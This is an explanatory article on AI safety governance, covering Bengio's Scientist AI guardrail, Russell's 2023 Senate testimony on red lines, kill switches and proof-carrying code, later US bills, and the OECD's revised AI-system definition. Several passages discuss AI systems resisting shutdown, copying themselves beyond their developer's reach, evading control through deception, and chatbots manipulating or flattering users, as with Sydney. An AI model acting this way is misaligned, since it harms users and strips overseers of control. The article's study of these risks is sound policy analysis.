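Scientist AI has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. The answers are probabilities that reflect how much the theories disagree. The system has no goals in the outside world and makes no plans, so it should have no reason to resist a shutdown. Researchers could use it to speed up science, and developers could use it as a guardrail around a machine that does act. The guardrail would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes serious harm and block the action if that probability exceeds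 a limit.

In the off-switch example, a guardrail would report a 30% chance of a loss of 20 and stop the action, regardless of whether the acting machine was confident or had the right formula for human preferences. This makes the proposal less vulnerable to Carey's objection, as long as the guardrail's own estimates are sound. But people still have to define harm and choose the limit, and a definition of harm can have gaps, like any other objective. Commercial demand is another difficulty, because companies want systems that carry out tasks, and a customer could turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing it.

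Developers have mostly chosen a third course, which is to write down how their models should behave. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's report, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Such codes resemble the role-based standards of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, except that the company writes them and the people affected have not necessarily agreed to them.

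A rule that a model must accept shutdown applies regardless of the calculation in the off-switch game. The model should stop even if it is 99% confident that it is right and its supervisor is wrong one time in ten, whereas a machine built on Russell's principles would carry on. The rule loses some value whenever the machine is right, but protects against its confident mistakes. Carey recommended much the same tradeoff, but for a small piece of software that engineers could verify. A written code works only through training, and nobody can inspect a large neural network and confirm that it has learned the clause about shutdown. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027.

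## The United States Senate hearing and forum of 2023

Companies can change the codes of conduct they write for their own models. In 2023 Russell asked the United States Senate for rules that would bind every developer. On 25 July he testified under oath to a Judiciary subcommittee alongside Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

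On 6 December Russell contributed a shorter statement to a Senate forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, led the forum, one of several closed-door sessions that autumn, according to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023). The guests included a venture capitalist, a trade union official and Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI. Bourgon (2023) explains in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that the organisers asked each participant for up to five pages in advance. These statements are the main public evidence of the advice given there.

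### How Russell explained objectives

In the standard model, people supply the objective, so a legislator can at least ask what it is. Russell's most unusual claim in July was that this no longer holds for language models, which "may be forming their own objectives". He suggested that a model learns the goals of the people who wrote its training text as separate "modes", much as it learns separate languages from mixed text. On this account, something in a conversation activates a mode, such as persuading someone to marry the speaker, and the model then tends to choose words that achieve that goal.

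Russell's main example was a conversation between Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, and "Sydney", a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. Sydney told Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, and it kept returning to the subject when he tried to discuss garden rakes. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts. Russell added that a model's goals need not be consistent, so it might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

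The conversation with Roose fits this account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which the model was continuing a familiar kind of love story and had no aim beyond the next few lines. Researchers could not settle the matter by inspecting the model. Even with an open model, where they could read every number, they could not work out in 2023 what the model was trying to achieve. Russell was not certain either. In July he told the senators that models "probably absorb" human goals. In December he wrote in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) that "one expects" them to have human-like objectives, but also that they "may acquire" such goals.

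*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) compares giving a machine a goal to writing a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so the other party can follow its letter and exploit the gaps, even while fully understanding its purpose. Bengio also warned that a machine might come to protect itself without anyone intending it. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, had read the written testimony and raised this fear in his opening remarks, describing a device "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off".

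### Why he did not ask for his own theory to become law

Russell had spent a decade developing assistance games, in which a machine has to learn what a person wants. In a footnote, he told the senators that assistance games were a general framework for provably safe and beneficial AI, but that the technology was "far from sufficiently well developed" for the law to require it as a template.

Regulators can approve a standard nuclear reactor design because engineers know why it is safe, but no comparable design existed for AI. Russell compared the methods that companies used, such as training on human ratings, to reactors that leak constantly and often explode. He also saw no way to ban only the systems that threaten humanity's survival, because nobody knew how to identify them in advance.

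He therefore recommended outer limits on behaviour. His proposals would allow a machine to pursue a fixed objective, with no uncertainty about human preferences, as long as it stayed within the limits. The proposed rules include none of his three principles for designers. He acknowledged that the limits were necessary but not sufficient for safety, and hoped they would push companies to do research that might later make a stricter law possible.

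### Burden of proof on developers

In his December statement, Russell mainly argued that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before releasing it. He pointed out that governments already treat nuclear power, aviation and medicines this way. If a provider could not show that its system met the criteria, he wrote, "so be it". In July he had said that sandwiches were subject to far more regulations than AI.

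It is difficult to define what the developer must prove. Russell conceded that "safe" was too vague, so he wanted proof that a system would not do certain specific things. At the hearing he mentioned the nuclear industry, which once had to show that a design would suffer a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years. The standard later rose to a million years and then ten million. Engineers can calculate such figures because they understand the materials and the backup systems. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a lightly edited record of the hearing, quotes Russell as saying that AI researchers were "in the infant stages" of a comparable understanding.

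Drug regulators approve medicines on the statistical results of trials, sometimes without knowing how a drug works. A similar rule for AI would be feasible, but it would not give Russell the guarantee he wanted. If a chatbot defames nobody in 10,000 test conversations, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still defame people 30,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, but hostile users will look for cases that the testers missed.

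### Red lines

The December statement lists three kinds of behaviour that no system should exhibit: copying itself or breaking into other computers, divulging classified information, and defaming real people. The July testimony also covers guidance on making biological and chemical weapons. These are red lines, meaning that no benefit would excuse them. Some are much easier to check for than others.

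Investigators can often establish from computer logs that a system has copied itself or entered another machine, and testers can measure whether a system is able to do so. A law against these acts would need to exclude permitted cases, because ordinary cloud software copies itself when demand rises and companies hire specialists to break into their own networks. In 2023, nobody could prove that a capable model would never copy itself or enter another machine without permission.

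A developer cannot check a model's answers for classified information without knowing what that information is, so the government would have to show its classified material to the testers or do the testing itself.

On defamation, Russell had real cases to draw on, including an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely described as convicted of bribery and an American law professor whom it falsely accused of sexual harassment. But courts decide whether a statement is defamatory after it has been made, using evidence about truth, harm and fault. In American law, a public figure must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and it is unclear how that test would apply to a chatbot.

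Russell included defamation alongside self-replication partly for the incentive a ban would create, although a false story about a mayor does not threaten human control. In 2023 language models rarely had a chance to copy themselves, but they routinely invented facts about people, so a ban on defamation would affect every major developer at once. In his opening statement, which CHAI published as *AI Regulation*, Russell answered "This is no excuse" to companies' objection that their models had no notion of truth.

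He expected companies to respond by learning how their systems worked, but a simple filter on names can stop a model from defaming a particular person without anyone understanding why it did so. In December 2024 the Ars Technica article *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* reported that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names, including the mayor's and the professor's.

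### Withdrawal from the market

A system that crossed a red line would have to leave the market at once, and its provider might be fined. At the hearing Russell said that it should stay off the market until the company could show that the system would never do the same thing again. He argued that this threat would redirect more money towards safety than any public agency could provide. By his figures, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into start-ups pursuing general-purpose AI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation.

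Withdrawal is easy to check and enforce when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can stop the service. Deciding when to require it is harder. If one violation were enough, every leading chatbot of 2023 would have had to close. If the law tolerated some violations, somebody would have to choose an acceptable rate, and Russell did not suggest one. Regulators would also need to hear about violations, and AI companies had no general duty to report them. Russell agreed with Blumenthal that such a duty would have to come first. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that consumers often ignore recalls and that the law would need "a cop on the AI beat".

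### A duty to be able to stop the machine

The termination obligation came from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, had developed in 2018. Russell proposed that every provider have a demonstrably effective way to stop a system, including all copies and any active programs that the system had created. Providers would have to use this mechanism if they detected certain conditions, such as self-replication. In his spoken remarks, Russell called the mechanism a kill switch.

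This answer to the off-switch problem differs from the one in his theory. In an assistance game, a machine leaves its switch alone because it is unsure what people want. Here the law requires a working switch whatever the machine believes, which is closer to the separate shutdown module that Carey had recommended. An inspector could test the switch by ordering a drill and checking whether every copy on the company's servers stopped.

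An inspector would learn little from a drill about the emergency that Russell had in mind. Once a system has copied itself to other people's computers, its developer may have no access to them. The developer can easily meet the obligation while it still has control but may be unable to afterwards, so the obligation works only if somebody detects the escape very early. Amodei supported such a mechanism at the hearing because, he said, tests should keep dangerous systems off the market but testers would sometimes be wrong, "perhaps repeatedly".

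### Licensing, registration and a new agency

Russell said that effective regulation requires licensing providers and registering hardware, software and possibly large training runs. To show that this need not be onerous, he noted that an American restaurant needs about ten permits and that some 50,000 new restaurants open every year. These requirements are the easiest of his proposals to check, because a regulator can count chips and computing operations without solving any scientific problem. However, a register shows who has a powerful system but not whether the system is safe.

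Russell gave four reasons for a dedicated agency. It would bring expertise into government. It could change its rules faster than Congress could pass laws; he cited the European Union, which had needed to add a section to its draft AI Act to deal with language models. It could represent the United States in international negotiations. He also argued that AI's growing share of the economy would eventually make an agency unavoidable. When Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked each witness for one or two priorities, Russell chose the agency and the removal of systems that cross red lines.

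### Computers that refuse unproved software

None of these rules would stop a criminal who ignores them, and Russell thought it practically impossible to police the spread of software. Chips are easier to control because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He therefore suggested that computers should check every program before running it. They would run only programs they could establish were safe, whereas existing machines run anything they do not recognise as malicious.

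A simple version would look for the digital signature of an authorised software producer, as many web browsers already do. The more ambitious version relies on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1997. A program's author attaches a mathematical proof that the program has some property, such as never writing outside its allotted memory. Finding the proof may take a lot of work, but checking it is quick, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. The computer needs to trust only its own checker, not the author or a licensing authority.

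A signature check would be possible with existing technology, but somebody would have to decide who may sign, which brings back licensing in another form. Proofs avoid that problem but work only for properties that can be defined exactly. A proof could show that a program does not write outside its memory, but not that it does not help anyone build a weapon. The program that runs a language model is also mostly repeated arithmetic, which might pass many safety checks because the danger lies in billions of learned numbers and in what people and other computers do with the output. Russell admitted that the change would be "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

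### What the rule for open-source copies would demand

Developers of open-source models publish the files so that anyone can download, alter and run them. In December Russell said that withdrawal from the market should also apply to every copy of such a model. He concluded that copies "must be self-registering and must include regulator-activated termination code". Each copy would have to add itself to an official register when somebody installed it, and then keep checking for an order to shut down.

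A copy on a computer without an internet connection could do neither. A user who has the files can also delete the code. Russell's statement calls it "trivially easy" to strip the safety training from open-source models, and a termination routine would probably be no harder to remove. The rule could work only if computers blocked altered copies, so it depends on the hardware proposal. Without such hardware, a developer could comply only by not publishing the model. The switch would also carry a risk, because an attacker in control of it could shut down the model for every hospital or business that relied on it.

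Bengio and Amodei shared Russell's concern about open release but proposed simpler answers. Bengio, a lifelong supporter of open-source software, suggested that governments stop companies from openly releasing more of the largest models. Amodei saw little danger in small and medium-sized models. For larger ones, he wanted to challenge supporters of open release to find safeguards that users could not remove. Russell also raised liability, arguing that a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets could not escape blame with a warning label. After the December forum, Schumer took a more favourable view of openness. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he said that competition in the open-source community could help advance safety and security controls, provided that the leading developers changed their approach.

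### What Bengio and Amodei advised

All three witnesses wanted independent testing and more money for safety research. They also supported Blumenthal's suggestion that AI companies be required to report serious failures. They differed on when the state should intervene and on what should count as evidence of safety.

Bengio organised his advice around four things that governments can influence: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems' goals match human intentions, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world. Most of Russell's rules take effect when a company releases a product. Bengio wanted governments to intervene earlier, by restricting or banning the development of very advanced systems that might form their own goals until there was clear evidence that they were safe. This covers a gap in Russell's approach, because a system could escape from a laboratory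 before anyone tried to sell it.

Bengio also assumed that some people would break the rules. He wanted several non-profit laboratories, jointly supervised by allied countries, to develop defences against rogue AI. If one of the countries stopped being a democracy, the others could then still respond. He told the senators that good regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of a hundred", but he did not show how he arrived at the figure.

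Amodei concentrated on the nearer danger that AI could help people make biological weapons, which Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he said that existing systems could supply some of the missing steps, though unreliably, and that systems two or three years later might supply them all. He thought policymakers might best approach the long-term risk of losing control of AI by practising on more immediate risks.

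He mainly recommended that new models be required to pass safety tests during training and again before release. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, oversee this, and told the hearing that he did not mind whether Congress created a new agency or used existing ones. The tests could eventually measure whether a system was able to escape human control. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

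Amodei acknowledged that the science of testing, on which his plan relied, was "in its infancy", and that companies often could not discover what a model might do without first giving it to many users. A test before release would therefore miss some of the behaviour it was meant to catch. He wanted Congress to fund better measurement. Russell told the senators that he preferred methods with mathematical guarantees to "best effort" ones. Those guarantees would be stronger than Amodei's tests but did not yet exist for language models, whereas a government could begin testing immediately.

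### Who gains from licences and from talk of extinction

Critics argued that these proposals would protect the companies they were supposed to restrain. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source software. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Both men had interests of their own, since Ng invested in AI start-ups and Meta published open models.

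Ng expressed a similar view at the December forum. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he described fears of catastrophe as "vastly overhyped". In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, was also sceptical and called it misleading to claim that AI developers are playing God.

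Other critics feared that talk of extinction would distract from harms already taking place. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, made this case against an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to focus on the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without consent and the concentration of power.

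Hawley raised two of these concerns at the July hearing. He feared that one, two or three corporations would control AI, and he questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at 10% or more. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report about Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and abusive text for ChatGPT for average pay of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, conditions that none of Russell's safety rules would have improved.

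Russell's comparison with restaurants only partly answers the charge that his scheme would favour large firms. Permits need not be expensive, but the main cost would be proving that a system is safe, which a large company can spread over hundreds of millions of users and a small one cannot. Bengio addressed this problem more directly by proposing to require registration only above a certain amount of computing power, which would exempt most small developers. He would also oblige a substantial fraction of licence holders to serve the public through public funding or global public-good objectives. Blumenthal worried that industry might capture the agency itself, so he wanted citizens to be able to sue AI companies directly.

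The rule on defamation is harder to explain as a favour to large companies, because in 2023 it would have threatened their most successful products. It also weakens the charge that warnings about extinction distract from present harms, since the people ChatGPT defamed had already been harmed. In his July testimony, Russell discussed bias, disinformation, manipulation and lost jobs before extinction. The objection that regulation favours large companies is stronger against a law that contains only licensing, because those companies could obtain licences and carry on much as before.

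### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023, six weeks after the hearing. The table compares the framework with Russell's main proposals and lists people and texts that had put forward similar ideas before he testified.

| Russell's proposal | In the framework? | Earlier examples |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and registration | Yes, for advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Sam Altman of OpenAI, May 2023 |
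| New agency | Yes, an independent oversight body | Altman, May 2023 |
| Right to know that one is dealing with a machine | Yes | The EU's draft AI Act, 2021 |
| Burden of proof on developers | In part: licence holders must run testing and risk programmes | Existing law on medicines and aircraft |
| Red lines on self-replication and intrusion | No, though it would prohibit some other harms, such as sexual deepfakes of real people | – |
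| Withdrawal from the market | Not mentioned | Altman, May 2023 (loss of licence) |
| Termination obligation | No | The 2018 guidelines |
| Hardware that checks for proof of safety | No | Necula, 1997 |

The framework contains the ideas that many people were already proposing and omits those most particular to Russell. Altman had recommended a licensing agency to the same subcommittee in May. In June the executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee that the country might need a new agency and a way to license AI software. Blumenthal listed licensing, testing and a new regulator in his opening remarks on 25 July, before any witness spoke.

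According to the senators, the hearings did matter. *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2023) presents the framework as following several hearings with leaders from industry and universities. It names Altman, Amodei and Brad Smith of Microsoft, although Smith had not yet testified, but does not name Russell or Bengio. Russell may still have reinforced the senators' existing views, in July or when he briefed Senate staff in April, but no public document shows that he changed them.

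At the hearing, Blumenthal told the witnesses that Russell had recommended an obligation to be able to terminate an AI system, and that Microsoft called this "safety brakes". The framework from Blumenthal's office requires safety brakes for companies that use AI in high-risk situations. Its examples are telling people when AI makes a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. These measures protect someone denied a loan by a bank's software, but they do not give anyone a way to stop a machine that is copying itself.

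### From the executive order to the 2026 midterms

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). President Joe Biden acted sooner, signing an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order defined the models it covered to include those that might evade human control through deception.

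The order resembled the witnesses' advice in several respects. Bengio had proposed registration of models above a computing threshold, and Amodei had wanted a larger role for NIST, which the order directed to write testing guidelines. Both ideas were already circulating, however. Bengio's testimony links to a Carnegie Endowment article on a national registry for large models, published two weeks before the hearing. The order required companies to report their test results but not to get permission before releasing a model, so it left the burden of proof unchanged. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

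The Senate's forums led to the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* in May 2024. It lists nine forums, including one on safeguarding against AI risks. The group asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, leaving open the question that Russell had wanted the Senate to settle.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for testing before deployment and would penalise those who refuse, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The tests would cover both loss of control and use as a weapon. The bill is closer to the witnesses' concerns than the 2023 framework was, and it most resembles Amodei's testing regime. The Department of Energy would run the programme.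 Developers would receive feedback, and the results would help the energy secretary design a permanent system, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The testing requirement is still weaker than Russell's rule, which would keep systems that could not meet the standard off the market.

By October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That puts the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of what Russell had recommended. It also differs from Amodei's 2023 testimony that models should have to pass tests before release.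 Anthropic promised to rewrite another part of the draft, which would have overridden some state laws.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Transformer judged that strong legislation had become much more likely (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026). It would still need the signature of Trump, who told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

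## The OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system

Russell advised OECD officials on the definition of an AI system in 2023, and the OECD revised it that November. The new text describes AI systems as working towards "explicit or implicit objectives", while the earlier version mentioned only objectives that people had defined. Legislators in Europe and the United States have since put the new phrase into binding law.

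The definition determines what the OECD's AI principles apply to. It opens the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains those principles. OECD countries chose to define "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is a more tangible thing for policy to act on.

### What changed

| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | A machine-based system | A machine-based system |
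| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Input | No mention | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
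| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD gave its reasons in a post titled *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*. The clause on input reflects the fact that a system works from rules as well as data, and that either may come from people or machines. An image-recognition program, for example, infers its output by passing a picture's pixels through a neural network, which returns a label.

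The OECD added "content" to make clear that the principles apply to generative AI. It considers text and images a subset of predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the addition clarifies the scope more than it widens it. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act already included the word. The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are also real, in that they accept actions from the system and send inputs back. It did not explain the change from "influencing" to "can influence", but under the new wording a system counts even if nobody has yet acted on its output.

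The old sentence on autonomy could suggest that a single system's autonomy rises and falls, but the OECD meant that autonomy differs between systems. "Adaptiveness" covers systems that keep changing after release, such as speech recognition that adjusts to one person's voice. The OECD's *What is AI?* (2024) explains that this matters for safety because test results from the day of release may no longer hold once the system has changed. A regulator would need assurances about every future version, with any data the system might receive.

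### Objectives that nobody wrote down

The OECD illustrated implicit objectives with a self-driving car and ChatGPT. The car's programmers have given it traffic rules. It stops at a red light because a rule requires it to, but nothing in its software represents the rule's purpose of protecting lives. This matters in unforeseen situations. If a lorry with failed brakes is approaching from behind, a driver who understands the purpose may roll forward through the red light, while a car that has only the rule stays where it is.

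Nobody explicitly programmed ChatGPT's objectives. In the OECD's account, the model acquired them partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that later stage, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. If the raters tend to prefer flattery, the model learns to flatter, even though nobody instructed it to.

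The word "implicit" therefore covers two nearly opposite situations. The car's designers have a purpose that the car itself lacks. The chatbot may have a purpose that no designer chose, which is the situation Russell had warned the senators about.

The OECD presented its wording as the scientific consensus. Few researchers would dispute that objectives can be implicit, but the post's claims about language models are more confident than those in Russell's Senate testimony.

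The OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum on 5 March 2024. It sorts objectives into four overlapping categories:

- The developer writes the objective into the system, as in a game-playing program.
- The objective is implicit in rules, as in the car that stops at red lights.
- The objective is implicit in training data, as in a language model. The engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data".
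- Nobody fully knows the objective in advance, and the system learns about it by interacting with people. The memorandum's example is a recommender system that gradually narrows down what a user prefers.

The last category is close to an assistance game, and it is the clearest trace of Russell's theory in the OECD's account of objectives. Its example, a recommender system, is awkward for him because he accuses such systems of changing their users. The definition only determines which systems count as AI, and it covers both machines that pursue a fixed objective and machines that are unsure what people want. The memorandum does not recommend one kind over the other.

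Although the OECD deleted "human-defined" from the definition, according to the memorandum a system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who started its development, even when the objectives are implicit. The memorandum leaves liability for harm to each country's law.

### Russell's part in the change

Russell influenced the definition long before he discussed it with OECD officials. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) traced the 2019 wording to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. The book describes an intelligent agent that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The OECD's expert group of 2018–19 acknowledged that it had adapted this account, and its "AI system" is almost identical to the book's agent. The textbook also heavily influenced the definition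 of AI in the US defence authorisation act for 2019, according to *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019).

Earlier editions of the textbook assumed that people supply a machine's objective, which Russell now calls the standard model. The phrase "human-defined objectives" in the OECD's earlier definition expresses the same assumption. That definition was itself derived from his textbook when he advised the OECD to revise it.

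Russell's log dates the first of these meetings to 26 January 2023. He wanted more than a new definition. In a keynote at an OECD forum on 19 April, he urged policymakers to endorse assistance games and to allow only AI systems that came with a proof of safety, according to the OECD's summary (2023). The OECD's definition includes neither proposal, but it reflects the criticism behind them, since it no longer assumes that people specify what a machine is trying to achieve.

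Some commentators credit Stuart Russell with the whole revision. Karathanasis (2023), in *Defining AI Systems*, describes him as the person "behind the new definition" and attributes the OECD's reasons to him, but offers no other evidence. It is unclear who wrote the OECD's post (2023). The Living Library, a digest of policy writing, credits it to Russell, while the Digital Government Hub lists it under Karine Perset, who headed the OECD's AI unit. Both could be right if Russell and Perset wrote it together. Russell's OECD profile page lists two posts by him on AI futures, but not this one.

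The dates make it even harder to credit one person with the phrase. On 7 March 2023, eight months before the OECD adopted it, negotiators in the European Parliament agreed on a definition that contained "explicit or implicit objectives", according to Akin Gump's *EU negotiators agreed on a definition of AI* (2023). That was 40 days after Russell's first listed meeting at the OECD. He may have proposed the phrase there, and the parliamentarians may have taken it from an OECD draft. He may instead have given it to the parliamentarians directly, since he was also advising them. Or somebody in Brussels may have written it first and the OECD may have adopted it from there, which would fit the OECD's stated aim of aligning its definition with rules being prepared in the EU and Japan.

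NIST also dropped "human-defined" when it adapted the OECD's 2019 definition for its risk management framework, which refers to "a given set of objectives". It published the framework on 26 January 2023, the day of Russell's first listed meeting.

The OECD's digital policy committee approved the draft on 16 October 2023, and the Council, which represents all the member countries, adopted it on 8 November. Russell advised on the definition during the revision, and the official reasons for the change closely match his published views, so he probably contributed to it. But the OECD might have dropped "human-defined" without him, especially after ChatGPT had given governments a reason to re-examine their definitions.

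### From soft law into binding law

The Commission's original AI Act proposal used "human-defined objectives" and tied the definition to a list of programming techniques. The Parliament preferred a newer phrase and dropped the list. Member states worried that the law would cover traditional software, so they tried to limit it to machine learning, logic and knowledge-based approaches, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act Institutions Debate Definition of AI* (2023). Eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* reports that the negotiators settled on the OECD's approach in December 2023.

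Article 3(1) of the final Act contains both "explicit or implicit objectives" and the OECD's clause on inference. It differs slightly on autonomy, keeping the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had just abandoned as ambiguous. It adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, followed the OECD more closely. Article 2 of its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence repeats the 2023 definition almost word for word, including the sentence on autonomy. The main difference is that outputs "may", rather than "can", influence an environment. California adopted the phrase about objectives in a 2024 statute, AB 2885, which gave several state laws a common definition of AI.

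The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act took the phrase "human-defined objectives" from the OECD's 2019 definition, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Act's definition of AI. Biden signed the order nine days before the OECD replaced the phrase.

| Text | Date | Objectives | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | May 2019 | Human-defined | Soft law |
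| US National AI Initiative Act | January 2021 | Human-defined | Binding |
| Commission's draft AI Act | April 2021 | Human-defined | Proposal |
| NIST framework | January 2023 | "a given set of objectives" | Voluntary |
| European Parliament's position | June 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Negotiating text |
| Revised OECD Recommendation | November 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Soft law |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Binding |
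| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Binds states that ratify it |
| California AB 2885 | September 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Binding |

The new phrase removes a possible defence. Suppose a chatbot persuades a user to hand over money, although nobody told it to. Under the 2019 wording, its developer could argue that the product fell outside the definition because no human had defined this objective. The argument would have been fairly weak, because engineers do define a language model's training objective, which is to predict the next word. But a court would have had to decide whether the relevant objective was that one or the one the chatbot appeared to pursue. The 2023 wording covers the system in either case.

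The definition only determines whether other rules can apply to a system, not whether the system is lawful. Under the AI Act, the duties that follow depend mostly on what the system is for and how risky it is.

### A definition that excludes very little

A thermostat shows how hard it is to distinguish AI systems from other machines. It is a machine that has an objective, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, receives the temperature as input, and produces a decision that changes a physical environment. The sentence about autonomy and adaptiveness does not exclude it, because systems may "vary" in both and the definition sets no minimum. The requirement for an objective also excludes almost nothing, because objectives can be implicit and an observer can attribute some purpose to nearly any program.

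Whether the thermostat qualifies then depends on whether it "infers" how to produce its output. The OECD uses the word both for running a finished system and for deriving a model from data when building one. A thermostat with a hand-set threshold would probably not qualify under the second meaning. But the OECD also counts systems whose knowledge people wrote by hand, such as the chess program Deep Blue. It concedes that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum, and suggests that lawmakers add criteria for particular uses.

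Under recital 12 of the EU's AI Act, the definition of an AI system should not cover systems that automatically carry out rules written solely by people. This is hard to reconcile with the OECD's example of a self-driving car, whose implicit objective comes from such rules. A real self-driving car would still qualify under the EU definition, since it uses machine learning to recognise traffic lights and pedestrians. But a system that only followed written rules might count as AI for the OECD and not for the EU, even though their definitions are nearly identical. The European Commission issued guidelines on the EU definition in 2025.

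Sun and colleagues raise a different problem, the boundary between an AI system and an AI model. They reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, and found that most regulatory definitions derive from the OECD's. They also found that the OECD's successive revisions made the boundary less clear. The 2024 memorandum variously treats a model as:

- a core component of a system;
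- a representation of something;
- a function that turns inputs into outputs;
- a simulation of how the environment changes;
- a policy that selects actions.

A model that only predicts the effects of an action leaves the choice to another component, whereas a policy makes the choice itself.

Soft law can tolerate such differences, but the AI Act gives separate duties to providers of models and providers of systems. If a language model has acquired objectives, they are somewhere in its trained parameters. The definition attributes objectives to the whole system, which also includes the interface, filters and instructions that a different company may have built. Sun and colleagues cite the Chinese AlienChat case, in which a court convicted an app's developers of producing obscene material and blamed components of the app, not the underlying model, for eliciting it. Sun and colleagues propose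 that "model" should mean the trained parameters and architecture, and "system" the model plus everything needed to use it.

Aspen Digital criticises "machine-based" for leaving people out of the picture, including those who label the training data.

### Overriding, repairing and decommissioning

The definition describes machines. The OECD's advice on controlling them is in its principles, which member countries revised on 3 May 2024. Under principle 1.4(b), mechanisms should ensure that systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" (OECD, 2024).

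Overriding, repairing and safely decommissioning an AI system are different powers. In a hospital that uses AI to rank emergency patients, a doctor overrides the system by treating someone it ranked low, and an engineer repairs it by correcting the fault. The hospital decommissions it safely if staff have another way to rank patients when it goes offline. Principle 1.2(b) adds that organisations should build in a "capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse. The 2019 version referred to "human determination" instead.

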